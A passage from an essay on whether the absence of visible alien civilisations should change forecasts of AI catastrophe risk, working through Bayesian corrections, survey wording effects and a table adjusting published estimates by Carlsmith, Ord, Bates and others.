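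This undermines the premise that other civilisations run roughly the same risk as humanity. If only a third of the others fail, the rest might expand on purpose, and most of the expansion that astronomers fail to see would be aligned. The absence of visible aliens could then be little evidence about why humans in particular might fail. One reader thought Soares's view of aliens too generous, and wrote that, given his beliefs about AI on Earth, he should expect to meet a paperclip-making machine built by ant-people sooner than the ant-people themselves. This reply is fair unless humans are worse than average at building AI safely, which nobody can check without another species to compare them with.

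*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* denies that "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's probability of disaster, is a useful number, because the Great Filter leaves a big unknown ahead. But being not too worried about the conventional AI catastrophe already implies giving it a low probability. The unknown filter makes the overall probability harder to estimate, but people still need a rough estimate to decide how much effort to spend on each danger.

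### Whether forecasters can ignore the silence

A forecaster who believes the filter is early has a straightforward reason to ignore the absence of visible aliens. But even Sandberg and his co-authors' ranges suggest an *r* of about 0.4, which supports a small correction.

The correction can be close to zero if the forecaster also gives the quiet world a very low starting probability. With an *r* of 0.4, a starting probability of 0.5% rises to only about 1.2%. If the forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe in an ordinary world and a 20% chance in a quiet one, the silence lowers their estimate by about half a percentage point.

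However, someone who leaves out the silence because life is rare should be ready to change their estimate of AI risk if life turns out to be common. Suppose astronomers found enough independent life on other planets to bring *r* down to 0.01. That person would then have to raise the probability of a quiet world from 0.5% to 33%, and their estimate of AI risk would be about 23 points lower than before they considered the silence.

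Another defence is that the figures are so unstable that the correction is too small to matter. Bates's respondents gave an average risk of 23.2% when asked outright, but their average answers to the separate steps multiply to 18.7%. Carlsmith changed his estimate by five percentage points. Both differences are larger than the correction most forecasters would need to make for the silence if *r* is about 0.4.

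Surveys of AI researchers are even more sensitive to wording. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan interviewed Grace about a 2016 survey that she and her colleagues sent to researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of them replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, but put the date when machines would be able to take over every occupation about 120 years away. Grace thought the two questions should be basically equivalent. The researchers also gave dates about a decade earlier when asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached than when asked for the probability for a given year.

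These answers are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern dates rather than risks. But they show that an estimate can depend much more on the wording of a question than on a modest piece of evidence about aliens. Even a small error can matter, though, if forecasters all leave out the same evidence, because averaging their figures partly cancels unrelated mistakes but doesn't remove a shared one. And the correction is small only for people who think an empty sky was fairly likely anyway.

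Probably the most common-sense defence is that there is better evidence on Earth. Researchers can test AI systems and look inside them, whereas nobody has examined an alien one. If someone knew exactly how human-built AI would behave and what people would do with it, nothing about other civilisations could change their forecast. Similarly, a doctor who has conclusive test results for a patient no longer needs to know how common the disease is.

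The evidence about AI is not conclusive in this way. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks recalled that disagreements about most risks were a matter of degree, but those about AI were fundamental. The institute later ran a second exercise focused on AI. It makes sense to look for other evidence when well-informed people disagree this much about the direct evidence, but the absence of visible aliens is poorly suited to settling their dispute because it can't be used to distinguish dangerous machines from ambitious people.

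Direct evidence also can't simply replace the silence, because tests of AI systems mostly change the estimated risk within each kind of world, while the silence changes how likely each kind of world is. Direct evidence can even determine whether the silence raises or lowers the overall estimate. Suppose someone puts AI risk at 30% in an ordinary world and 20% in a quiet one. With the worked example's starting probability and an *r* of 0.4, the silence lowers their overall estimate by about 0.7 percentage points. Engineers then find a way to align AI that cuts the risk in an ordinary world to 10%, but the risk in a quiet world stays at 20% because it comes mostly from misuse. The silence should now raise the overall estimate by about 0.7 points.

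### Applying the correction

The next table applies the earlier model to several of these figures, only as an illustration. It treats each published number as the chance of an AI catastrophe if the world is ordinary, and assumes a 20% chance if the world is quiet. The probability that the world is quiet again starts at 5%, and the silence raises it to 11.6% if *r* is 0.4 and to 84% if *r* is 0.01. The last two columns give the change in total AI risk in percentage points.

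| Estimate | Figure | Change if *r* = 0.4 | Change if *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates, geometric mean | 1.6% | +1.2 | +14.5 |
| Carlsmith, first figure | 5% | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| Carlsmith, later figure, and Ord on AI | 10% | +0.7 | +7.9 |
| Future Fund | 15% | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Grace | 19% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Bates, experts asked outright | 39.1% | −1.3 | −15.1 |
| An imaginary pessimist | 90% | −4.6 | −55.3 |

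If *r* is 0.4, only the pessimist has to change their estimate by much more than one percentage point. If *r* is 0.01, the corrections at both ends of the table are too large to ignore. Someone who accepts SIA and leaves out simulations would make an even larger correction, ending at about 20% whatever figure they started with.

Estimates below 20% rise and estimates above it fall, but only because the table assumes everyone assigns AI the same risk in a quiet world. A pessimist who puts the risk at 90% in both quiet and ordinary worlds would stay at 90%. Someone who puts it at 10% in an ordinary world might put it at only 5% in a quiet one, because other disasters usually come first there. With *r* at 0.4, their estimate falls by 0.3 percentage points instead of rising by 0.7.

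The published figures also cover different periods. Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and Ord's covers a century, but the worked example has no deadline. If half of the AI catastrophes in a quiet world happened after Ord's century, the risk within that century would be 10%, the same as his figure for AI, and the silence would require no correction. Definitions also affect the size of the correction. Bates excludes harm from AI that people deliberately direct, so if misuse accounted for half of the AI risk in a quiet world, the correction to the 1.6% would be about 0.6 points instead of 1.2.

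Ord's figures are the easiest to use for overall existential risk, because he gave both a total and a figure for AI. If we ignore his time limit and assume his figures describe an ordinary world, the risk there is 10% from AI and 16.7% from all catastrophes. In the quiet world of the worked example, these risks are 20% and 60%. Before accounting for the silence, a 5% chance of a quiet world makes total AI risk 10.5% and overall existential risk 18.8%. With an *r* of 0.4, the silence raises them to 11.2% and 21.7%. AI's share of overall risk falls from 56% to 51%, so Lewis's claim that the silence should reduce this share would be correct, even though the estimate of AI risk would rise slightly.
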